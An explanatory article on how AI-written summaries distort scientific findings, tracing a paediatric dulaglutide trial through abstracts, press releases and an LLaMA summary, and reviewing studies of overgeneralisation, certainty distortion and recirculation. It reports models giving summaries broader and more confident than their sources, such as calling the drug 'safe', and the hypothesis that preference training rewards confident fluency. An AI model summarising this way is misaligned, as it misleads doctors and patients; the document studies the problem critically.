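# How AI-written summaries distort scientific findings as they spread online

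## How a research finding becomes a summary

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, as do the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Many people now learn about scientific research through these systems. A student might paste in a paper and ask for the main points, or a patient might ask whether a drug works. The summaries are quick and readable, but they sometimes differ from the research in small ways that change its meaning. Researchers who study the problem mostly ask whether a summary is *faithful*, meaning that it claims no more and no less than its source, whether or not the source is right.

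People rewrote research findings several times long before AI summaries existed. The results section of a paper becomes an abstract (the short summary at the top), then often a press release, then news stories. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide is a convenient example because so many versions of its findings are public.

### The dulaglutide trial on its way to the public

The trial, AWARD-PEDS, enrolled 154 people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes and a high body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). All were already treating the disease with lifestyle changes alone or with the drug metformin, and some also took insulin. The investigators randomly assigned them to weekly injections of placebo, 0.75 mg of dulaglutide or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin, or A1C, which reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months. After 26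 weeks, A1C had risen by 0.6 percentage points on placebo, and had fallen by 0.6 points on the lower dose and 0.9 points on the higher dose. BMI changed no differently on the drug than on placebo.

The abstract in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had already lost plenty of detail from the findings. Archdeacon (2022), in *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action*, assessed the same trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He recorded that boys made up about a fifth of the placebo group but about a third of the groups on the drug (an imbalance he thought too small to matter much), and that young patients had about 37% lower exposure to the drug than adults. The abstract omits both points. It reports that stomach and bowel side effects were more common on dulaglutide, but gives no rates. Its concluding sentence keeps most of what a doctor would want: the dose,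 the comparison with placebo, the 26 weeks, the kind of patient and the lack of any effect on BMI.

The manufacturer's press release, Eli Lilly's *Lilly's AWARD-PEDS trial investigating use of Trulicity® (dulaglutide) in youth and adolescents* (2022), puts some detail back, including that vomiting affected 15.5% of patients on the drug and 3.9% on placebo. But its subheading leads with the most flattering number, an A1C reduction of "up to 1.5%" against placebo, which applies only to the higher dose. The American Diabetes Association's *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents* has a bolder headline, which ends with "Uncontrolled Diabetes" and doesn't specify the type, although dulaglutide is not for type 1. The word "breakthrough" came from the trial's lead investigator, whom the association quoted. Lower down, the release gives the doses,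 comparator, duration and BMI result correctly.

News writers made similar choices. HealthDay's *Once-weekly dulaglutide ups glycemic control in youth with T2D* (2022) opens with the present-tense claim that dulaglutide "is superior to placebo" for young people with type 2 diabetes. It gives the doses and duration in the second paragraph and the BMI result in the third, and it omits the side effects. Contemporary Pediatrics summarized the finding in its headline, *Dulaglutide effective in children with type 2 diabetes*, without indicating that the trial had no patients under 10.

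So most of the details survived the human rewrites, but further down the page. A one-sentence AI summary has no further down.

### How a language model writes a summary

To summarise an abstract, a user gives the model the text and an instruction. The model calculates the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Glossary* for users that a model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. People then rank alternative outputs, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.

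*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If each candidate token *i* has a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). For example, if only "was" and "is" could follow the word "dulaglutide", and the model would choose "was" 73% of the time at temperature 1, it would choose "was" 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At 0 it would always pick the more likely word, though Anthropic warns that in practice identical inputs can still produce different outputs. A low temperature makes a summary more predictable but not necessarily more accurate. If "is" had scored higher, the model would have picked it every time at temperature 0.

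An AI-written summary depends heavily on whether the model is given a source. A chatbot asked whether dulaglutide works in children may answer purely from what it learned in training, from text that included abstracts, advertisements and headlines. Its answer is then not based on any particular document. With *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches for relevant pages and passes their text to the model, which writes its answer from them. Some of what the model learned in training can still end up in the answer.

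Google tells website owners that AI Overviews use retrieval. The system also runs several related searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out", and links to supporting pages. An answer about dulaglutide could therefore combine the journal abstract with a press release and a trade headline, and some of this material would have lost its details before it reached the model. Combining pages also creates problems that a summary of one paper does not have. One is *grounding*, which is whether the page cited for a statement supports it. Another is *smoothing*, which turns mixed or conditional evidence from several sources into one conclusion stronger than the evidence warrants. Google warns on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

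### What one AI summary kept

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had LLMs summarise abstracts and articles from leading journals and found that most of the models broadened the findings. The dulaglutide abstract was in their sample. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in young people with type 2 diabetes. Here is that sentence against the one that concludes the abstract:

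| In the abstract's conclusion | In the LLaMA 3.3 sentence |
|---|---|
| Weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg | Missing |
| Superior to placebo | "Effective", with no comparison |
| Through 26 weeks | Missing, and now in the present tense |
| Youths with type 2 diabetes | Kept |
| On or off metformin or basal insulin | Missing |
| Better control of blood sugar | Kept |
| No effect on BMI | Missing |
| Nothing about safety | "Safe" |

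Peters and Chin-Yee quote only this sentence from the summary, and the rest may have included the dose or the duration. But people tend to copy a single sentence, so it is fair to ask how someone who reads only this one would understand the finding.

### Five kinds of distortion

A summary can misrepresent a finding by widening its scope, making it sound more certain, turning an association into a cause, crediting a claim to the wrong source, or omitting a limitation or a null result. The LLaMA sentence clearly illustrates only some of these errors.

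The *scope* of a finding is the set of people, doses, conditions and times to which it applies. A summary *overgeneralises* when its scope is wider than the source's. LLaMA's sentence does this by dropping the doses and the 26 weeks, and by replacing "was superior", which describes what happened to certain patients in one trial, with "is an effective and safe treatment option". The new wording is a *generic*, a statement about a whole category that leaves the reader to infer the quantity. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example "children like sweets", which could mean some children, most or all.

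A rewrite can make a finding sound more certain without widening its scope. Scientists mark doubt with *hedges*, words such as "may" and "suggests", and a rewrite can drop them while keeping the topic, patients and numbers the same. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *certainty distortion* for a change in how sure a claim sounds after a model rewrites it, when the rewrite is meant to preserve the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the model's paraphrase attributes the space to the disease.

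The dulaglutide investigators stated their conclusion without hedging, so the summary had no "may" to drop. It added confidence by using the word "safe". The abstract reports only a safety profile consistent with the one in adults. Only 103 patients took dulaglutide in the first 26 weeks, and a harm that affects one patient in a hundred over that period would have had about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of them. Eli Lilly's own press release still carried the drug's standing warning that it was "not known" whether it was safe and effective in children.

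The one error LLaMA's sentence does not make is turning an association into a cause. Participants were randomly assigned to get dulaglutide or not, so the investigators could attribute the difference in blood sugar to the drug. Studies that only observe people rarely allow this, because people who differ in one habit tend to differ in others. Another pair of sentences in Peters and Chin-Yee shows the error. In a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's version, each healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. Archdeacon noted that boys in the dulaglutide trial had lower exposure to the drug than girls and a slightly larger measured benefit. A summary would make the same error if it said the lower exposure caused the larger benefit.

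A correct claim can also be attributed to the wrong source. Anyone who reads a summary of an abstract will assume that the abstract supports all of it. The dulaglutide abstract did not call the drug a safe treatment option. The FDA came closest to that judgement five months later, when it extended the drug's approval to patients aged 10 and over, as *FDA clears dulaglutide for adolescents* (McDermid, 2022) reported. If a search answer linked LLaMA's sentence to the journal article, readers would attribute the regulator's judgement to the trial.

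Every summary omits things, so an omission counts as a distortion only if the missing piece would change what a reader concludes. Leaving out the BMI result is a distortion by this standard. It is a *null result*, meaning that the investigators looked for an effect and did not find one, and they thought it important enough to include in their concluding sentence. Dulaglutide belongs to a class of drugs well known for weight loss in adults, so a parent who read only LLaMA's sentence could easily expect the same for a teenager. The missing side effects matter too, since vomiting was about four times as common on the drug as on placebo.

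Not all of these distortions make a claim stronger. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a human-written report of a study about fathers who discuss weight with their adolescent children. The report changed the fathers to "parents" and the adolescents to "kids", and it turned a correlation with dieting and unhealthy weight control into a cause of eating disorders. But it also added the word "could", which made it sound less certain than the paper, so a test that looked only for lost hedges would have missed the other changes.

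### Faithful and true

A faithful summary of a mistaken study will be false, and a summary can also make true claims that the study doesn't support. Researchers who label errors in AI output therefore have to decide whether to check for faithfulness to the source or for truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes both standards. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support in the reference text. Under the factual standard, it fails only if a claim is untrue.

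A sentence in a summary is faithful if the source document implies it. It contradicts the source if the document implies that the sentence is false. Additions are sentences that the document neither implies nor rules out. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) divides additions into "Out-Dependent" sentences, which knowledge from outside the document supports, and "Fabricated" sentences, which the document and outside knowledge together do not support.

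The difference hardly mattered in practice with older models, because most of their additions were wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), a study of one-sentence news summaries, found that over 90% of the additions were erroneous. The models pretrained on a large body of text had the highest share of true additions. Present-day LLMs have been trained on far more text, so a larger share of their additions is probably true, and a reader who checks the true ones against general knowledge will notice nothing wrong.

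Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by their faithfulness to the source. They counted any broadening beyond the source as an overgeneralisation, and did not assess whether the scientists' own conclusions were warranted. They reasoned that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what is in that text.

LLaMA's sentence is a good test of that choice because it is close to true. When they ran the model in March 2025, the FDA had already approved dulaglutide for patients aged 10 and older, and Archdeacon had found its efficacy "convincingly demonstrated" at both doses. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of the drug class, describes the stomach and bowel symptoms as mostly mild and short-lived. On this evidence, "Out-Dependent" is a fairer label than "Fabricated" for "effective and safe".

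Omitting the dose is harder to excuse, because adults can also take dulaglutide at 3.0 or 4.5 mg a week, while the paediatric approval covered only 0.75 and 1.5 mg. When Archdeacon signed his memo in November 2022, the study the FDA had required of the higher doses in 10- to 17-year-olds was still outstanding. A doctor who had only LLaMA's sentence could not know that the paediatric evidence covered doses only up to 1.5 mg.

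## Three views of AI summaries of science

People agree that LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide left things out, but they disagree about how much that matters and whether the model is to blame. On what could be called the *bias view*, LLMs themselves tend to make broad, confident claims, and this is a public risk because so many people use them. On the *access view*, summaries let people understand research they could not otherwise follow, and much of what critics count as error is either already in the source or just the result of using plain language. On the *recirculation view*, a bad summary does little harm until other writers and later models use it as a source. A person can hold more than one of these views.

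### The bias view

Peters and Chin-Yee argue that most of the models they tested are biased, because the models' errors tend to go in one direction and do so again when the models summarise the same texts again. Random mistakes would narrow findings about as often as they widened them. Belem and colleagues make a similar argument about certainty, which most of the models they tested raised more often than they lowered.

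Models introduce some overgeneralisations themselves rather than copying them from the source. Peters points out, in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that many of the original articles had no problematic generalisations, but the models' summaries of them did. Scientists overgeneralise too, and in an article for The Conversation (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as a tendency that humans and machines share.

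Chin-Yee suggests that LLMs overgeneralize because experts often do so in the training text, for example by extending conclusions from Western samples to all people. Belem and colleagues suggest more specifically that a model may learn how each kind of text usually sounds and write that way, regardless of how much doubt the source expresses. Science journalists tend to favour confident, attention-grabbing language and drop the hedges in the original findings, while radiologists have settled conventions for expressing degrees of doubt. When Belem and colleagues asked for newspaper-style rewrites, two of the models switched to openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered". Journalistic style can't be the whole explanation, because the models also changed the certainty of findings when asked only to paraphrase.

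The same researchers wonder whether models reproduce familiar wordings of general claims from their training data. A radiology finding is about one patient, about whom the model has no prior information, so it has fewer familiar wordings to reproduce. The models did distort radiology findings less often than scientific ones.

The other main suggestion is that people unintentionally train the models to be overconfident when they rank the models' outputs, in a stage known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Suppose a rater sees two summaries of the dulaglutide trial. One gives the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and the other says that the drug is effective in young people. The shorter one is easier to read and sounds more useful, and a rater who doesn't check it against the abstract has no reason to mark it down. Peters and Chin-Yee think that enough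 judgements like this could teach a model to favour confident fluency over precision.

There is some indirect evidence for this. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering, which found that a preference for emphatic wording emerged after RLHF and that human preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty. But answering a question is a different task from rewriting a text, and they say the earlier work does not establish the cause of what they saw. Peters and Chin-Yee found that ChatGPT-4.5, still a research preview when they tested it, overgeneralised less than ChatGPT-4o, as they would expect of a model that developers had not finished optimising for users. But this is only one model, and it could differ from its predecessor in many other ways. They also mention *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training disrupts a skill the model already had.

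Belem and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that models strengthen the claims they tend to support and weaken the rest. They found that a model's stated position on a claim did not meaningfully predict how the model changed the claim's wording.

So the causes remain hypotheses. The bias view doesn't depend on them, since a one-sided error is a bias whatever produced it, but the remedy probably does. Developers could tell raters to check summaries against their sources, but a pattern learned from decades of science writing would be much harder to remove.

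The public risk comes from scale, because a press officer exaggerates one study at a time, whereas a popular model can exaggerate any study that users paste in. Peters warns that summaries could "present uncertain science as settled fact". He and Chin-Yee worry especially about trainee doctors and practitioners, who might prescribe unsafe or inappropriate treatments because a chatbot left out the limits of a trial. Belem and colleagues don't want summaries to hedge everything, because a rewrite that sounds less certain than its source can obscure a well-supported conclusion.

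### The access view

Most people can't understand papers outside their field. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific and technical backgrounds compared summaries from other disciplines with an LLM's simplified versions, and mostly found the simplified ones easier to understand. Simplification loses some precision when an everyday phrase replaces a term like "NP-hard", which has an exact meaning in computer science. But without the simplified summary, many readers would realistically read only a headline or nothing at all.

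Researchers may also be unusually hard to please. Nelson (2026), in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, tries to explain why authors objected so strongly when the digital library of the ACM, a professional society for computing, began to show AI summaries ahead of their own abstracts. Nelson, who serves on the library's board, thought that default was a terrible idea, but he suspects that authors were objecting to more than inaccuracy. He compares their reaction to the *uncanny valley*, the hypothesis that an almost-human animated figure disturbs people more than an obvious cartoon does. Authors happily let software translate their papers or extract keywords, but a machine-written text that rivals the abstract feels like an intrusion. Once they know that a machine wrote it, they will find fault with the phrasing even if they can find no substantive error.

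His other comparison is with *Gell-Mann amnesia*, the novelist Michael Crichton's term for how news readers notice the flaws in a report on their own subject, then trust the same outlet on everything else. Nelson thinks authors likewise judge AI summaries of their own work most harshly, but would find the same kind of summary useful for getting past the jargon of a neighbouring field. He calls his evidence anecdotal and doesn't claim that the summaries are accurate. He expects simplifications, and would like the library to offer several summaries for different audiences and let people edit them.

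The Gell-Mann comparison can just as easily support the bias view. Crichton's readers knew enough about their own subject to see real flaws in the article on it. Nelson tried AI summaries of a paper about proteins, a subject he says he knows nothing about. He found the one for a general audience the most accessible, but said he wasn't sure what else to evaluate it against. A reader in that position can tell that a summary is clear but not whether it is faithful to the paper.

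Another defence of AI summaries disputes what should count as an error. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a critique of Peters and Chin-Yee's study, Grawitch accepts that LLMs often loosen the wording of abstracts but objects to counting every such change as a mistake. If participants reported lower anxiety after an intervention, and a summary says "the intervention reduces anxiety", Peters and Chin-Yee count this as an overgeneralisation, even if many readers would reasonably infer the same thing from the results. Grawitch argues that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, authors are expected to interpret their results and explain why they matter, and they routinely generalise further than many of the summaries flagged in the study. Readers want a summary to include some of that interpretation. On his reading, the study measures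 "textual fidelity", or how closely summaries keep to the wording of their sources, and does not settle whether the broader claims are exaggerations or normal scientific inferences.

Some of this is right, and Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generics are sometimes legitimate and even necessary. In LLaMA's sentence, "effective" was a fairer inference from the abstract than "safe", and a method that only marks whether a summary is broader can't distinguish the two. But Grawitch makes the study sound narrower than it was. He describes the part on full-length articles as a comparison with summaries by human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with the articles themselves, and the summaries were again broader.

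The bias view's reply to the point about plain language is that readers don't all understand it the same way. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people how widely generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" apply. Laypeople took generics to apply more widely than most scientists did. A scientist may use a generic as shorthand among colleagues who will fill in the missing limits, but a lay reader may not fill them in. The two chatbots in the study rated generics as broader still. The researchers take those ratings as evidence only that the chatbots consistently treat generics as broad, well-supported claims, not that they believe anything.

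Supporters of the access view also argue that much of the overstatement was there before the AI summary. The American Diabetes Association had already put "breakthrough" in its headline about dulaglutide. Abstracts can overstate too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, an LLM interprets a paper's main result as stronger when it reads the abstract than when it reads the discussion. The study used one LLM and a small set of journals from a single publisher. Its finding seems to conflict with Grawitch's description of the abstract as the cautious part of a paper, but both could be true, since a discussion section can hedge the main result and still speculate freely about what it means.

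If abstracts and press releases already exaggerate, an AI summary does damage only to the extent that it is worse than what people would have read instead. Peters and Chin-Yee concede part of this. They compared AI summaries with ones that medical experts wrote for other experts, and they note that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

The human writing used as a baseline may also be changing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" have become rarer in machine-learning abstracts since LLMs arrived. This is consistent with hedges being lost when researchers write with LLMs, though the field's style could have changed for other reasons.

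### The recirculation view

An error in a private chat usually reaches only one reader. Once someone publishes the text, other people can quote it, search engines can retrieve it and developers can train models on it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as a main channel of communication and the largest source of text for training language models, so a change in how people produce web pages affects both.

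*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) argues that the claims an article makes available to the next writer matter, as well as the claims it endorses. Liu simulated communities in which LLMs wrote articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate material, and some of those articles became material for the next round. One false claim was that a NASA briefing in Washington had taken place in Houston. An LLM article reported that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston, and it gave Washington as the alternative. The article did not endorse the error, but it included enough information for the next writer to repeat it.

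Liu wrote about plainly false details, such as places and quotations, but the argument seems to apply to subtler distortions too, such as a lost dose or time limit. A web page might describe a drug as "reportedly safe for teenagers", and the next writer can drop "reportedly". Getting models to keep their hedges, the obvious remedy on the bias view, would then not be enough. Liu also points out that many articles may derive from the same account. They can look like independent confirmation to a reader, or to a model that combines search results.

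*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls the wider loop "epistemic recursion" to distinguish it from model collapse, in which a model's quality declines as developers repeatedly train it on AI output. The loop can occur without any new training, because an AI search tool can retrieve a page that another AI wrote yesterday. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reported on simulations of AI search in which models that relied on AI-written reference material became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations.

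Detail can also disappear by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses a simple case in which a model learns word frequencies from a body of text, generates new text to replace some of it, and repeats the process. A word with frequency *p* is missing from a new batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>. A word that occurs once in 10,000 words therefore has about a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000. If the new batch replaces all of the old text, the word is lost permanently.

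On average the word's frequency doesn't fall, so this process, which Riis calls drift, isn't biased towards confident language. It puts whatever is rare at risk of disappearing, which could include an unusual qualification. A steady shift towards confidence would need another cause, such as the bias that Peters and Chin-Yee describe. Riis's models are also far simpler than LLMs, and he doesn't claim that the same equations describe LLMs.

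Critics of the recirculation view usually reply that hardly anyone reads most of this text. Visokay and colleagues found that AI-generated text is most common, and has grown fastest, on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. Graphite, the search-marketing firm behind the simulations that Axios reported, says that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported the firm's finding that people wrote most articles that rank in Google or are cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity. Graphite suspects that AI-written articles also get less traffic, but it didn't measure that.

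This is reassuring about articles, but it doesn't cover AI Overviews or chatbots' own answers, which are probably the AI summaries that people see most. Pages with few readers can also end up in training data, since a crawler can collect a page that nobody visits. Keeping them out requires filtering, and Riis's analysis suggests that the effect depends on what the filter selects for. Selection for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve the richer structure of the public record, but he warns that in ordinary prose it may just reinforce whatever editors and readers already like. If they like confident sentences, filtering could make the distortion worse.

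### Where the views disagree

Much of this disagreement turns on questions that researchers can test:

1. Do AI summaries make findings broader? The bias view needs the errors to run mostly in one direction.
2. Do they make findings sound more certain, even when the people, doses and conditions stay the same?
3. When an AI answer cites a page, does the page support it? If it often doesn't, readers can't rely on the links to correct a bad summary, and the access view loses much of its appeal.
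4. Do human writers distort findings as much, and do readers notice? A fair comparison has to include the press releases and news stories that people would otherwise read.
5. Do newer models, better prompts or access to the full paper help? The bias view is much less worrying if its examples come from models that few people still use.
6. How far do AI summaries spread across the web, and do later writers restore the missing limits or lose more of them?
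7. Do the summaries change the models that developers train afterwards, or do filters and fresh human writing prevent it?
8. Can any test tell a reasonable inference from an exaggeration? Without one, Grawitch's objection will apply to the next study as well.

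## Do AI summaries make findings broader?

The models that people were using up to early 2025 mostly did make findings broader when summarizing them. It is harder to say how much broader, because that depends on what counts as broadening. The main evidence comes from the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which is also the source of LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs and compared them with the original texts.

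### How the study worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and half from broader journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, working back from December 2023. They also used 100 full-length articles on clinical studies, all from the medical journals. Several models summarised the same texts repeatedly, under different instructions and settings, which produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles.

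Four of the models were popular when the project began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. These newer models summarised only the medical texts.

Two researchers then read the claims about results in each text and labelled the text "restricted" or "generalised". A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them independently. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

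A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one generic claim, present-tense claim or recommendation. A summary that gave the dose, sample and duration in one sentence would therefore still count as generalised if the next sentence added a takeaway in the present tense.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

In the first kind of shift, a claim about particular people, or a stated number of them, becomes a generic claim about people. One abstract reported that exposure to disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs", and gave the size of that effect and three others. ChatGPT-4 wrote that disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". This summary replaced the participants with individuals in general and left out the effect sizes, which showed that beliefs moved only about half as much as feelings about climate action.

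The second shift is from past to present tense. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" daily premature atrial contractions (a kind of early heartbeat) than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these contractions. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as broader because it extends the result to the present.

The third kind of broadening turns a description into a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers described their results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" to prevent further illness in heart patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients. Researchers may hold back from giving advice because they think the evidence is too weak, although in this case they had already come close to giving it.

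### Counting the shifts

Peters and Chin-Yee count overgeneralisation in two ways. A *specific* overgeneralisation is a summary that contains a generalised conclusion when the original had none. The *overall* figure is the number of summaries with generalised conclusions minus the number of originals with them.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, an overall increase of 45 percentage points. Matching each summary with its own abstract gives 48 specific overgeneralisations, in which a restricted abstract became a generalised summary, and three changes in the opposite direction. The overall figure is the difference between these two counts, so it can be small even when many summaries changed in both directions.

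The models varied widely. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained a generalised conclusion when the instruction was simply to summarise the abstract.

| Model | Generalised summaries | Difference from the abstracts (20) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | +69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | +45 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | +31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | +30 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | +21 |
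| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | +20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | +14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | +11 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 |

The paper also reports a regression that adjusts for the instructions and settings. Compared with the abstracts, the odds of generalising were 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3. Ratios of odds are easy to misread. If 20 in 100 abstracts are generalised, the odds are 20 to 80. For ChatGPT-4o's summaries, the odds are 65 to 35, which is about seven times as high before any adjustment, but the share of generalised texts is only a little more than three times as high.

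In the same regression, six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalise. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest Claude as a safer choice for summarising science. Sorting the models by statistical significance makes the divide between them look sharper than it is. ChatGPT-4.5 had 41 generalised summaries and counted as significantly different from the abstracts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 and did not. ChatGPT-4.5's *p*-value was 0.047, which misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 given for this analysis in the paper's methods section.

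Although their results were "not significantly different," the newer Claude models did broaden findings, but much less often than ChatGPT-4o or LLaMA 3.3. Claude 3.7 broadened 22 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed two. If it had been equally likely to do either, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Only Claude 2 looks balanced, with 10 broadened and 13 narrowed out of all 200 abstracts.

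The models did worse on full-length articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were more than six times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the articles.

### A count of verb tenses

The combined count treats a text as "generalised" if it contains a generic, a present-tense result or a recommendation. But generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations such as "should be considered" are too. The label therefore means little more than "has a result in the present tense".

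The figures for the four older models support this. Under every instruction, the number of specific overgeneralisations equals the number of summaries that changed from past to present tense. The paper doesn't break down the newer models' results by type of shift, but it used the same definitions for them.

Tense is partly a matter of house style. Leading medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, which is probably why only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts counted as generalised. Across all 200 abstracts the number was 108, so 88 of the 100 from the general science journals must already have been generalised. That left very little room for the models to add more. On the science abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had a net increase of only three generalised conclusions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's had no net increase, and LLaMA 2's and Claude 2's had slightly fewer than the originals. Nearly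 all of the measured overgeneralisation by these older models was in medicine.

The models may still have been unfaithful outside medicine, because once an abstract has a present-tense claim, a summary can drop the sample size, the country and the time limit without changing the label. GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 of its 200 summaries but changed the tense in only 41, so at least ten summaries added a generic without adding to the combined count. The count therefore misses some changes that matter, as well as including some that hardly do.

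Looking at the shifts separately is more informative. In this table, the first number is how many of the 200 summaries made the shift, and the second is how many did the reverse. The summaries were again produced with a plain instruction to summarise.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA 2 70B | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-generic to generic | 31 / 13 | 51 / 17 | 53 / 20 | 13 / 12 |
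| Past to present tense | 23 / 9 | 41 / 8 | 43 / 17 | 10 / 13 |
| Description to recommendation | 3 / 4 | 5 / 7 | 5 / 10 | 6 / 9 |

Adding an unsupported recommendation is potentially the most harmful of these changes, since a doctor might act on it. But the models rarely did this, and all four removed recommendations more often than they added them, so there is no sign here of a bias towards giving advice.

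The shift to generics is the strongest evidence of distortion. It was the most common of the three shifts, and in every model except Claude 2 it ran mostly in one direction. It can also remove information that readers can't recover. They can guess from "does not increase" that a study found this in the past, but they can't work out from "individuals" who the participants were.

Even this category includes some mild cases. In one of the paper's examples, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer than no surgery among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison. In another example, the summary also dropped details. The abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3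 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations, without mentioning the 90 days or the osteoarthritis. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't count separately how often a shift to a generic removed a limit like this.

Readers seem to interpret conclusions slightly more narrowly when they are written in the past tense rather than as generics. In the later survey by Peters and colleagues, participants rated how widely a conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Across all groups, including the two chatbots, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones. Psychologists, who needed the cue least, lowered their ratings by about half a point more than laypeople did. Earlier work with laypeople had found no difference between the two wordings. Changing "reduce" to "reduced" both changes the tense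 and removes the generic, so the survey can't show which of the two mattered.

### Were the broader claims justified?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask this, and it is where Grawitch's criticism holds up best against the numbers. Two of the study's examples each add one to the tally, but they differ in how far they depart from the original findings. The coffee sentence is close to what any cardiologist would say after reading the abstract. The other example summarized an abstract reporting that a procedure to restore blood flow to badly affected legs "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". A surgeon can perform an operation successfully without helping the patient much, so "effective" is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

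Peters called the added generalisations "problematic" in the Utrecht University press release. He may have meant that the evidence didn't support them, but the study didn't test whether it did.

Experts would have to compare each broadened claim with the full paper to judge whether the data support it. Doing this for thousands of summaries would be slow, and experts would disagree about some of them. Until someone does it for at least a sample, the figures of 45 or 69 points are best read as how often models changed how broadly a claim applies, which is an upper limit on how often this particular change misled anyone.

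### Newer models and other fields

All ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. No published study seems to have repeated the scope test on models released in 2026.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in academic evaluations of AI generalise from the models tested to "AI" as a class.

Utrecht University's press release was headlined "Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings". Under the study's coding scheme, that headline counts as a generalisation because it uses the present tense to report results from ten models tested in the past.

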